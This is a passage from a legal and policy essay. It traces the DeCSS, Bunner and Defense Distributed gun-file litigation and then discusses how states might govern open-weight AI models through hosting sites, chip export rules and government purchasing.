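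Someone still has to decide to click, however. Lee Tien, a lawyer who later joined Corley's defence, had argued in a law journal that judges who speak of "functionality" are really talking about harm and skipping the question of who causes it. Kaplan agreed that the issue was harm, but replied that so many people want to break security measures, and copies spread so fast, that the only rational assumption is that someone will use such a program once it is released.

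That is a prediction, and the evidence for it was indirect. The studios conceded that they could not identify any case of someone unscrambling a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. They showed, however, that an investigator had downloaded between five and ten films taken from DVDs, and that advertisements for such films had multiplied after DeCSS appeared. Kaplan held that a threat of injury was enough. The prediction is fairly safe for a program with only one function, since anyone who runs DeCSS on a protected disc is using it for the purpose it was built for.

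The standard that Kaplan applied also helped the studios. Under the formula he quoted, a restriction is acceptable if the government's aim "would be achieved less effectively" without it. In *Junger*, four months earlier, Judge Martin had said that a rule must relieve the harm directly and materially. Kaplan cited *Junger* as support, but a restriction that people can evade meets his formula more easily than Martin's. Newman added that the government did not have to choose the mildest method available, such as punishing only the people who unscramble films without permission.

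Fletcher had been troubled most that Bernstein needed permission to publish from officials with wide discretion and no firm deadline. In the New York case, Corley needed no permission, and the studios had to prove in court that he had broken a statute. A government's ban on a dangerous program is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it is a specific prohibition enforced by judges than if it relies on an open-ended licensing scheme.

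Even so, Kaplan called his holding "very narrow" and gave it three limits. It covered programs that defeat access controls on digital copyrighted works. It applied where there was no other practical way to stop people from using such programs to infringe copyright. And the government had to be targeting what the program did, not any message it conveyed.

### Links to copies abroad

Kaplan had issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until trial, in January 2000. Corley took DeCSS down but kept linking to other websites that offered it. The final injunction therefore barred him from posting the program and from knowingly linking to it in order to spread it.

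Kaplan banned links largely for a territorial reason. If a linked website was American, he wrote, the studios could sue its operator directly, and a ban on links would add little. The ban mattered for foreign websites, because the DMCA arguably did not cover them and the studios arguably could not sue their operators in the United States. Kaplan could not order a foreign website to delete the file, but he could order an American publisher to stop linking to it. The foreign copy stayed online, and an American who knew the address could still reach it.

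Kaplan worried that publishers would become afraid to link to anything. He borrowed from libel law, which protects newspapers by requiring proof of what the publisher knew. Under his test, nobody would be liable for a link without clear and convincing evidence that they knew the program was on the linked site, knew it was unlawful to offer, and linked in order to spread it. Corley met all three conditions. The appeals court upheld the ban without deciding whether the Constitution required such a demanding test.

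Corley's side argued that a court could no more forbid the links than it could forbid a newspaper to print the address of a bookshop that sells obscene books. Newman thought the comparison failed because a court can close the shop before many people have visited it, while an online file can reach readers all over the world before any judge has acted. He admitted that the choice was between restricting some communication and tolerating some decryption, and he left that choice to Congress.

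### The burning pasture

By the time of the trial, hundreds of websites claimed to offer DeCSS, some of them to protest the lawsuit. Corley's lawyers said an injunction would be like locking the barn after the horse had gone. Kaplan said the possibility that it might be futile had troubled him, and gave two main answers.

His first answer was that if wide copying defeated an injunction, anyone facing a lawsuit would have an incentive to get as many other people as possible to copy the file before the hearing. Corley had in fact urged readers around the world to post it. His second answer was that an injunction restrains a particular defendant, and a person who is about to set fire to a pasture cannot excuse himself by pointing to a wildfire coming the other way. Each day that DeCSS stayed on a busy website, someone new might get it.

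These answers justify an order against Corley, but they do not show that it would protect the studios much. Kaplan addressed his amended final judgment in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000) to the remaining defendants and their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, not to the hundreds of other people who had posted the file. He hoped the decision would discourage them, but offered no evidence that it would.

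Kaplan's own account of how such programs spread gives some reason to doubt that removing one copy of DeCSS ten months after its release would achieve much. He distinguished an outbreak caused by a poisoned well, which ends when the well is closed, from a disease that passes from person to person, where finding the first patient accomplishes little. DeCSS, he wrote, was like the second kind, because everyone who received it could pass on a perfect copy. That is a good reason to stop such a program before its release. Under the test Kaplan applied, however, even a small benefit from removing a copy later could be enough.

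### The trade-secret claim in California

The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS to manufacturers, had gone to court before the studios did. On 27 December 1999 it sued dozens of people in California, including Andrew Bunner, who had posted DeCSS because he thought other Linux users would find it useful. The association claimed that DeCSS contained its trade secrets and did not rely on copyright.

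Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Someone who publishes it is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a person who had obtained it improperly. Because reverse engineering alone is not improper, the association argued that Johansen had broken the licence agreement for the player he reverse-engineered, and that Bunner should have known this.

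In January 2000 trial judge William Elfving issued a preliminary injunction against posting DeCSS. He refused to ban links to it because he thought such a ban would be overbroad and extremely burdensome. An appeal court then threw out the injunction as a prior restraint on speech, and the association appealed.

In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court reversed the appeal court. The justices agreed that the First Amendment covers code, but held that the injunction protected a property right regardless of any opinion Bunner held. They thought only an order forbidding disclosure could preserve property whose whole value lies in secrecy. They also gave little weight to Bunner's interest in publishing, because he had posted technical information without commenting on any public issue. Corley might have had a better answer to that point, because he had published the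 code with a news article.

Bill Lockyer, the state's attorney general, had argued for the injunction in person. In *Attorney General Lockyer Applauds Supreme Court Ruling Upholding Law Protecting Trade Secrets* (California Attorney General, 2003), he said the ruling made clear that the First Amendment does not protect piracy and the theft of trade secrets. The decision was narrower than that. The justices had assumed, without checking, that CSS was still a secret and that Johansen had obtained it improperly. Moreno (2003), concurring in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner*, took the holding to be only that the First Amendment does not rule out every preliminary injunction against publishing trade secrets. The case went back to the appeal court, which was to test the justices' assumptions.

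In the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), Justice Eugene Premo found no evidence of when Bunner had posted DeCSS, and therefore no evidence that CSS was still secret at the time. Online magazines had been telling readers since early November 1999 that they could download the program. The association had told the trial court that at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries had displayed it or linked to it. An injunction against disclosure could not protect a secret that no longer existed, so it restricted Bunner's speech without serving its purpose and was an unlawful prior restraint.

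The association argued that wrongdoers should not escape by spreading the secret widely, the same argument about incentives that had persuaded Kaplan. Premo was sympathetic, and quoted a passage Kaplan had also quoted, in which an earlier judge was "troubled" that any internet user could destroy valuable rights by posting them. But he thought the association's theory would make the general public liable for repeating something it had read in the news. He also noted that the person who first took a secret might still have to pay damages after it became public.

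Under Premo's ruling, a trade secret may survive an online posting that is obscure or brief, if the people who could profit from the secret do not learn it. He was reviewing a preliminary order on a thin record, and he stressed that a trial might have turned out differently. No trial took place, because the association had already dropped its lawsuit. The California Court of Appeal decided the appeal anyway, since the same questions could easily come up again.

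The code's earlier spread mattered in only one of the two cases because the claims were different. The association had to prove secrecy, so wide copying destroyed its claim. The studios had to prove only that Corley was offering a forbidden tool, and he was, however many other people were also offering it.

### Norway, and the reach of each court

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen over the development of DeCSS. A court acquitted him in January 2003, as TV Tech reported in *California court reversal leaves DVD-cracking code case in legal limbo*, and an appeal court acquitted him again later that year.

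The acquittals were consistent with Kaplan's ruling, because the Norwegian judges applied Norwegian criminal law to work done in Norway. But the same conduct could well have been unlawful in New York. The DMCA's anti-trafficking rule covers making a tool as well as distributing it, and Kaplan had written that even the creators of DeCSS could not credibly claim the exception for reverse engineering. By the end of 2003, Norwegian courts had twice cleared a Norwegian over writing DeCSS, while a US court order barred an American publisher from posting it.

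State borders inside the United States also mattered. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that the association could not sue a Texas man in California over something he had posted, according to CDRinfo's *Justices decree DVD show must go on*. When Elfving issued his injunction, he had already written that people might well disobey it, or courts elsewhere might not enforce it, but that this was no reason to refuse it.

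A state that bans a tool can therefore punish suppliers within its reach and make the tool harder to find from inside its borders, but it cannot make the tool unlawful elsewhere. The studios faced this limit even though an international treaty required its members to provide legal remedies against breaking such locks.

### Which theory a law on model weights would resemble

Trade-secret law fits the theft of a hosted model's weights well. The developer can ask a court to stop the thief and anyone who knowingly republishes the weights, but on Premo's reasoning, the developer must act before they become generally available. Trade-secret law doesn't help against an open-weight release, because a developer who publishes its own weights has given up the secret.

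A state that wants to restrict open-weight models would need something closer to the trafficking rule, under which a court can act against each new supplier however many copies exist. But the DMCA's three tests are a poor fit because they depend on what the tool is for. DeCSS did one thing, while a general-purpose model writes letters and translates contracts, and may also help somebody break into a computer network. The model's developer did not design it primarily for break-ins, does not market it for them, and can point to many other commercial uses. A model retrained specifically to attack networks and advertised for that purpose would come much closer to DeCSS.

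A law on general-purpose models would therefore have to define the forbidden item by its capabilities. The New York rulings do not exclude such a law, but neither court approved one. Because the law would restrict much lawful use to prevent some harmful use, the government would find it harder to show that the burden on speech is no greater than necessary. Kaplan's second limit would be a further obstacle if the government could prevent the harm by regulating chips or hosting companies instead. These difficulties arise only if the First Amendment covers weights, and Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it generally does not.

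US export rules contain both approaches. Under the general rule in section 734.7, publication ends control, much as it did in *Bunner*, but the exception for printable gun files works more like the ban on DeCSS. A rule on model weights could follow either pattern.

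## The view that a state may forbid delivery into its own territory: the gun-file cases

On this view, a state that cannot make a dangerous file unlawful abroad may still forbid anyone, wherever they are, to deliver it to people within its borders. The state need not stop people elsewhere from sharing the file. States already regulate goods this way. A state that bans fireworks can prosecute a mail-order firm for shipping them in, even though the firm sells them lawfully to its other customers.

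A law that restricts only delivery into one place can still work when copies exist elsewhere. But it makes the sender responsible for finding out where each recipient is, and it works only if the state can enforce it against publishers based elsewhere. Most of the litigation involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns. The federal government tried to stop the company from delivering files to foreigners, and New Jersey is still trying to stop it from delivering them to people there.

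### The Liberator and the letter of 2013

From late 2012 the company posted gun-related files that anyone in the world could download. They included files for two receivers, a magazine for the AR-15 rifle and the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made largely of plastic.

According to Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, the lower receiver mattered because it is the only part of an AR-15 that federal law treats as a firearm. It normally carries the serial number, so people can usually buy the other parts anonymously. Americans could lawfully make an unmarked receiver for their own use, as long as they did not pass it on. Making one by hand took tools and some skill. With Defense Distributed's files, a 3D printer could produce a plastic receiver, and the Ghost Gunner, a computer-controlled desktop mill that the company sold, could produce a metal one almost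 automatically.

On 8 May 2013 the State Department wrote to the company that it might have released technical data about weapons on the US Munitions List, and told it to take the files down while the department reviewed them. The government did not object to Americans having the files, but the department considered posting such data where foreigners could download it to be an export, which required permission in advance.

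The company complied and asked the department to classify each file. Under the regulations, an applicant can ask for a faster decision after 45 days, but the department took nearly two years and then refused to exempt most of the files. In the meantime, anyone could still get the files from The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The department restricted exports of the files the Ghost Gunner used to mill a receiver, but not of the machine itself or its manual.

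### What the Fifth Circuit left undecided

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department. They argued that the permission requirement was a prior restraint, and asked for a preliminary injunction so that the company could publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused. On 20 September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

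Judge Eugene Davis, writing for the majority, took no position on whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export, or whether the permission requirement was a prior restraint. Likely success on the merits is only one of four requirements for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must also show that the harm it faces outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the order would not damage the public interest. Davis found no error in the trial judge's conclusion that the company had shown neither.

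Davis reasoned that if the court wrongly refused the injunction, the company would lose its rights for a time. If the court wrongly granted one, whatever the company posted before the final judgment would stay online "essentially forever" on foreign websites, so a temporary order would in effect be permanent. Supporters of the first view argue that control is pointless because nobody can recall copies, but Davis treated the same fact as a reason to be cautious before allowing a release.

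The company replied that its files were already on The Pirate Bay. Davis answered that the company planned to post many more, so most of the potential harm had not happened yet. That answer is sound for new files but does little to justify keeping the old ones off the company's website.

Davis wrote in a footnote that publication limited to US citizens would unquestionably be legal, and that the case concerned only unrestricted worldwide download. The company could therefore avoid the federal restriction if it found a way to limit downloads to US citizens.

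Judge Edith Jones dissented, writing that in nearly forty years of export controls the State Department had never before taken action against anyone for posting files on the internet. She thought its reading of the regulations was irrational and violated both the export statute and the First Amendment. The department's own conduct gave her view some support. In June 2015 it had proposed adding a clause about making technical data available on a public network to the definition of "export", and it had still not adopted it. The proposal at least suggests that the existing text was unclear, though an agency may propose such wording just to confirm what it already believes.

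The full Fifth Circuit declined to reconsider the case (*On Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2017). The company then asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The Justice Department opposed the request (*Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, 2017), and the Supreme Court denied it in January 2018.

### The settlement and the Seattle lawsuit

In April 2018 the government was still arguing in court that 3D-printed weapons posed "unique threats to world peace". According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019), the government settled later that month. The State Department agreed to modify the Munitions List temporarily so that the company could distribute its files immediately, and to send a letter authorising the company to publish some of them online. The trial court therefore never answered the questions that Davis had left for it.

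Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle to stop the change. Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily blocked it on 31 July 2018, days after the company had put its files back online.

These states asked a court to preserve a federal export rule, which restricted supply to foreigners, in order to protect people at home. This made sense as long as the company offered its files on an open website, because a publisher that cannot tell whether a visitor is in Berlin or Boston has to refuse both. A publisher that can tell them apart can comply with the export rule and still supply every American, so a state that wants to keep the files out needs its own law.

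### The move to the Commerce Department and the origin of paragraph (c)

In May 2018 the State Department had also proposed permanently transferring export control of most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns up to .50 calibre, along with their technical data, to the Commerce Department. It reasoned that these guns gave the United States no critical military advantage and that many were sold in ordinary shops.

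The transfer had a large side effect for printed guns because the Commerce Department at first planned to apply its general rule on published software to gun files too. The company could therefore have taken its files outside the EAR just by posting them.

A trial judge later found that about 12 per cent of the public comments on the State Department's proposal objected to its effect on printed guns. Nelson (2021), in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, thought the share might be as high as 33 per cent. The Commerce Department responded by adding paragraph (c) to section 734.7, the exception for files ready for a printer or machine tool. Both departments issued their final rules on 23 January 2020, and the State Department relied on the Commerce Department's rule to argue that the transfer would not harm national security.

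Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued that day, again in Seattle. They argued that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown. That was a fair description for files outside paragraph (c), such as designs that still need conversion before a printer can use them, but an exaggeration for the files that paragraph (c) covers.

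Judge Richard Jones granted the states a preliminary injunction on 6 March 2020. He mainly criticised the procedure the Commerce Department had used to add paragraph (c), but he blocked the State Department's rule, and only as it applied to files for printing guns. The Commerce Department could take over regulation of the guns themselves, while the State Department continued to regulate the files.

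On 27 April 2021 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction by two votes to one and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Judge Ryan Nelson (not the Thomas Nelson who dissented in *Bernstein*) concluded that the courts could not review the transfer, so he did not consider whether it was wise or whether the departments had followed the right procedure. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the "designation" of items as defense articles, and he read that bar as also covering removals from the list. Congress had also exempted the Commerce Department's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute normally used to challenge federal rules. Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, objected that the new system would escape proper oversight. The injunction remained in force until 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

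After the ruling, the states could not use this route to make the federal government keep stricter control of gun files. By the same reasoning, a publisher could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a new Commerce Department rule restricting other files, including model weights. The publisher would have to bring a constitutional claim, as Karn did.

### New Jersey's own law

In July 2018, before the Seattle case was decided, New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, demanded that Defense Distributed stop publishing gun files "for use by New Jersey residents". He relied on the state's general law of negligence and public nuisance because it had no statute on the subject yet. According to the company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), he also urged its internet service providers to drop it as a customer.

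That November, the legislature passed a statute making it a second-degree crime to distribute certain digital instructions "to a person in New Jersey" who is not registered or licensed there as a gun manufacturer. The statute covers instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm or a firearm component.

The offence depends on where the recipient is. A Texan who sends a Liberator file to a neighbour does not break New Jersey law, but may break it by sending the same file to Newark. The statute defines "distribute" to include publishing, displaying or advertising a file or making it available online, with or without payment, and attempting to do so. On that wording, a publisher takes a risk by leaving a download page open to people in New Jersey, even if none of them has used it.

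The company alleges that New Jersey wrote the law with it in mind. According to its complaint, Grewal named the company's founder, Cody Wilson, at the signing ceremony and warned, "we will come after you."

By then the company had tried to control where its files went by mailing them to customers on drives and memory cards. A parcel to an American address is close to the domestic publication that Davis had said would be lawful. But mailing a drive to an unlicensed customer in New Jersey would violate the new statute, which covers distribution "by any means".

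In 2020 the company resumed distributing files online, but it now screens visitors and sends files by encrypted transfer to those it approves. Krause records that the company refuses people outside the United States, as well as "residents of and persons in" New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

This screen does not match the statute exactly. The company refuses an unlicensed New Jersey resident who is visiting Texas, although the statute concerns only people in New Jersey. It also accepts any federal firearms licence, while the statute exempts people whom New Jersey has registered or licensed as manufacturers. A federally licensed dealer in New Jersey who does not manufacture guns might therefore pass the company's check without qualifying for the exemption.

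Even so, New Jersey's law changed what a Texas publisher does. People without a federal licence cannot lawfully get the files from the company's website while they are in New Jersey. If they live there, the company will refuse them even when they are out of state. They may still be able to get the files elsewhere.

### What the Third Circuit decided

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued to challenge both Grewal's letter and the statute. A federal trial judge in New Jersey dismissed the lawsuit in September 2023, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026.

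Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, rejected the plaintiffs' argument that all computer code is protected expression. She wrote that "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" is outside the First Amendment. Anyone who claims First Amendment protection for code has to show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas.

She wrote, borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank would be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. She added that laws against distributing ransomware do not violate the First Amendment merely because programmers wrote it. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to sheet music because people always compose and play music to express something, and a score cannot by itself carry out a practical task.

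The plaintiffs also argued that the files were protected because they contained information. Krause thought they had more in common with navigational charts, which courts have held to be outside the First Amendment even though they convey facts. One court had compared an aeronautical chart to a compass and contrasted it with a book about mushrooms, which it considered pure expression. One weakness of this analogy is that the mushroom case concerned whether a publisher must compensate injured readers, and a ban interferes with publication more directly than liability does.

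To decide whether the First Amendment covers particular code, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code;
- how the people who write or use it interact with it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

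The court did not apply these factors to gun files in any detail, because it found that the complaint did not describe the files well enough to show which ones fell under the New Jersey statute. The company had listed file formats but had not explained which of the technical ones were computer-aided design (CAD) files and which were computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files, which are ready for a printer. Its phrase "files concerning" the Liberator could have meant a history of the pistol, which the statute does not restrict.

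The plaintiffs also did not show that the restricted files expressed anything. They called the files important technical, scientific, artistic and political expression, but Krause treated this as a conclusion without supporting facts. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add the missing details, and they had declined.

The Third Circuit therefore did not hold that gun files are unprotected as a class. Krause wrote that the court had "no occasion to consider the specific properties of CAD and CAM files". The court also did not hold that New Jersey's statute satisfies the First Amendment, because it never decided how strictly to test the law.

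Commentators described the result very differently. Everytown Law, the legal arm of a group that had supported New Jersey in the case, overstated the ruling in the title of *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The court had found only that these plaintiffs had not shown a barrier. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described some benefit for technology companies, whose code could qualify for protection if judges found it expressive enough. The plaintiffs complained of "legal technicalities" in the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026). That description is fairly accurate, although the trial judge had told them how to fix the problem.

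The court did reject two other challenges. The plaintiffs said the words "may be used" were too vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause replied that the statute concerns only whether a file can program a printer to make a gun or part, which a jury can decide on evidence. The plaintiffs also claimed a Second Amendment right to make guns. That claim failed because they had not alleged that the law had stopped any of them from printing one.

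Two claims that bear more directly on territory never reached the Third Circuit. In the trial court, the plaintiffs also relied on the Commerce Clause, which limits how far one state may burden trade with the others, and on the federal arms-export statute. They lost on every claim and did not appeal on these two. The Third Circuit therefore left open whether, apart from any question of speech, a state may restrict what a publisher in another state sends into it.

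### The objection that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*

In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed argues that the Third Circuit considered functionality at the wrong stage. The Sixth Circuit in *Junger* accepted that source code is covered by the First Amendment and considered its function only later, when weighing the government's reasons. The Third Circuit considers function first, so a publisher can lose before the state has to justify the restriction. The company points out that courts do not treat threats or incitement this way. Both cause practical harm, but judges still ask under what conditions the government may punish them.

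The company also objects to the burden on plaintiffs. A publisher of an unfamiliar kind of file must now explain in its first court document how the file works, who uses it and what it conveys, before it can obtain any evidence from the state. In remarks published by Courthouse News, Wilson called the ruling a "purposeful evasion of the question" and denied that the company had failed to describe its files.

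The two courts disagree, since Krause expressly rejected the reasoning in *Junger*, but the company might not have won in the Sixth Circuit. *Junger* concerned source code that a professor had written to teach students, and Krause doubted that design files fit the distinction between source code and object code. The petition avoids this difficulty by referring to "communicative computer code", but the parties dispute whether these files communicate ideas.

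The company's best factual argument is that its files "do not self-execute". Making a gun from them takes additional software, equipment and human judgment. This makes them look more like the recipe that Judge Newman distinguished from DeCSS, which could take effect at a click. But showing that the files cannot make a gun alone does not show what ideas they express. The argument is also weaker for CAM files, which the complaint itself described as "ready for insertion" into a printer.

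New Jersey's public defence of the law is about access to guns. After the ruling, its attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, wrote that printed guns would let anyone, including felons and domestic abusers, get an untraceable weapon without a background check. A court would weigh this need for the law only after deciding that the First Amendment applied. The state's main support on that first question is the Third Circuit's reasoning that, if the First Amendment covered every file that conveys information, the state would have to justify even a law against spreading computer viruses under it.

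### The dispute over Texas or New Jersey

The parties spent much of eight years arguing over where to hear the case. The company and the foundation sued Grewal in Texas in July 2018, but the judge dismissed the suit in January 2019, ruling that his court had no power over a New Jersey official. The Fifth Circuit revived it in August 2020 because Grewal had deliberately aimed his enforcement at Texas. A state that threatens a publisher in another state may therefore have to defend its law in a court there.

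In April 2021, however, the Texas judge transferred the claims against New Jersey to a federal court in that state. A year later, a divided Fifth Circuit panel held that the transfer was wrong. Because the case had already moved, the panel could only tell him to ask for it back. The New Jersey court refused in July 2022, again that October, and a third time in June 2023, after a new judge had taken over. Between those refusals, another Fifth Circuit panel complained that a trial court in New Jersey could in effect nullify the Fifth Circuit's decision.

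Defense Distributed told the Supreme Court that, before this case, no reported decision had rejected a request to return a lawsuit after an appeals court had cancelled its transfer. It argued that respect between courts required the New Jersey judge to return the case, since otherwise two appeals courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same lawsuit.

The Third Circuit sided with New Jersey on this too. Krause wrote that the Texas court had sent a request, not an order, and that the New Jersey judge had been free to decline it after considering it. The plaintiffs had also contributed to the problem by not asking for the transfer to be put on hold, missing the deadline to oppose merging the case with their other lawsuit in New Jersey, and waiting almost two months before asking the Fifth Circuit for an emergency order.

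The procedural dispute reflected a disagreement about territory. The Fifth Circuit saw the case as an outside official's attempt to suppress a Texas company's publishing, and thought that Texas's interest in the case "cannot be overstated". The New Jersey court saw it as a challenge to New Jersey's gun laws. Both descriptions are accurate, because when someone in New Jersey downloads a file, the company is publishing it in Texas and delivering it into New Jersey.

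Other publishers have sued far from the state whose officials they oppose. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2026), CTRLPEW and four other plaintiffs sue San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general in a federal court in Florida. According to Defense Distributed's petition, the Florida judge called the Third Circuit's test persuasive two weeks after Krause's ruling, and refused temporary relief because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts to apply it.

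### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026. They asked whether the New Jersey court could keep the case, and whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further proof that it is expressive. The Court declines to hear most of the cases brought to it.

The Supreme Court docket for No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. On 24 September the Court requested a response, which suggests that at least one justice wanted to hear the state's side. New Jersey filed its brief in opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December 2026 the docket showed no later entry, so the justices had not yet announced whether they would take the case.

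If they decline, the dismissal becomes final for these plaintiffs. Another publisher could still bring a complaint that describes each file and what it communicates. New Jersey could also prosecute someone under the statute, and the defendant could raise the First Amendment. The state would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the file could program a printer to make a gun or gun part.

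## The view that a state can govern hosts, chips and users after release

People who hold this view accept that nobody can recall a published file, but argue that a state can still make it expensive to host, hard to run on a large scale and risky to sell. In their view, a state can govern the file without controlling every copy, just as it can tax without collecting everything people owe.

New Jersey's gun-file statute applies to the sender, who may live in another state. Under this view, a state instead governs the hosts, chips and users in its own territory, so the publisher's location matters much less.

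### From banks to chokepoints

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, two American law professors, gave the argument its best-known form in their book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They were answering the common 1990s belief that the internet would put people beyond the reach of territorial governments. They argued that a foreign website may be out of reach, but people depend on local intermediaries to find it, connect to it and pay it. These intermediaries include internet providers, search engines and banks, which have staff and assets that a government can threaten. In 2002, for example, Citibank agreed with New York's attorney general to stop processing card payments to online casinos. The casinos stayed online, but Citibank's customers had to find another way to pay. On Goldsmith and Wu's account, such a measure works if it makes access difficult or expensive enough that most people give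 up, even if some get around it.

Khawam applies similar reasoning to open-weight models in an argument about chokepoints, places where many users depend on a few suppliers. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied on one chokepoint, the company's own servers, but once a developer publishes its weights, its servers are no longer a chokepoint. The remaining possible chokepoints are hosting sites, chips, government purchasing, commercial users and possession of the file itself.

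### Hosting sites

Most people download open weights from a few large sites, the best known being Hugging Face, an American company. Others pay to use a copy on a cloud company's servers. These businesses are easy to identify, and at least one developer relies on this. On 27 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, but *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. If Moonshot can find these hosts and charge them, a government can find them too.

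China offers an example of this kind of control. In 2023 Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China without special software, but Chinese developers could still get many of the same models from domestic sites and unofficial mirrors. The block mostly redirected traffic rather than stopping it.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration considered a milder measure in 2025, an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. Sharma described a similar order as still under consideration in September 2026. Such an order would work as Goldsmith and Wu describe, by raising the cost of hosting. But no host can honestly guarantee that a large model is secure, so cautious companies might treat the order as a ban.

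The administration has moved slowly, partly because American companies objected. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models. A federal review of AI risks left out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the omission partly to a campaign led by the chip company Nvidia and a new association of small technology firms.

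### Chips and cloud computing

Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy weights. The most detailed measure that relies on this is the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence when an exporter knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

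The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of how much computing a chip can do. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several sites that work as one. The licence requirement also applies if an operator starts with other customers and later switches the chips to Chinese customers. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

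The department can also act against companies it suspects of passing chips on. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that, in the same month, it added seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Singapore's Megaspeed, to the Entity List of foreign companies and people to whom exports need a licence. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not say that any diversion had happened. By default, it will refuse licences to send them anything subject to the EAR.

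These powers are substantial, but they do little to control weights that are already public. The November rule is based on computing power and the location of the customer's parent company, not on which model the chips run. It does not cover a Kenyan bank that runs Kimi K3 in a local data centre, or a Chinese firm that rents 500 H100s, which is more than enough to run a large open model. The rule also repealed an export classification that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for certain model weights.

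Chip controls affect future models more than released ones, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy. Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. A state that slows the next release therefore has some influence over people who already hold the earlier weights.

Chip controls can also work against the state that imposes them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to constraints, including its shortage of computing power. Open models give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. The controls may therefore slow Chinese developers while giving them another reason to publish their models.

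### Government purchasing

A government has the clearest authority over its own computers. Sharma writes that every restriction Congress had enacted on Chinese models by September 2026 worked through government purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove models made by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from its systems within 30 days.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security extended the approach to most civilian agencies. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that agencies had to remove DeepSeek's models and any technology that others had developed using them. The second requirement is much harder to meet, because a supplier can retrain a DeepSeek model, rename it and build it into a product without the buyer ever learning where it came from. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies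 to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) called tracking such third-party uses a major challenge. The order did not affect private computers or personal use.

The stated reasons for banning DeepSeek at US federal agencies fit some uses better than others. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that US officials pointed to servers in China and the chance that China would obtain sensitive data. Those risks arise when an employee uses DeepSeek's own app. An agency that runs the weights on its own disconnected machine sends nothing to China, although the model could still have hidden flaws or produce slanted answers.

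Purchasing rules are cheaper to apply before agencies have come to rely on a product. Sharma draws a comparison with the removal of Chinese network equipment, made by Huawei and ZTE, from rural American networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. Replacing a model should usually be easier than replacing a radio mast, but the cost grows as agencies build more software around the model.

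### Commercial users and the Entity List

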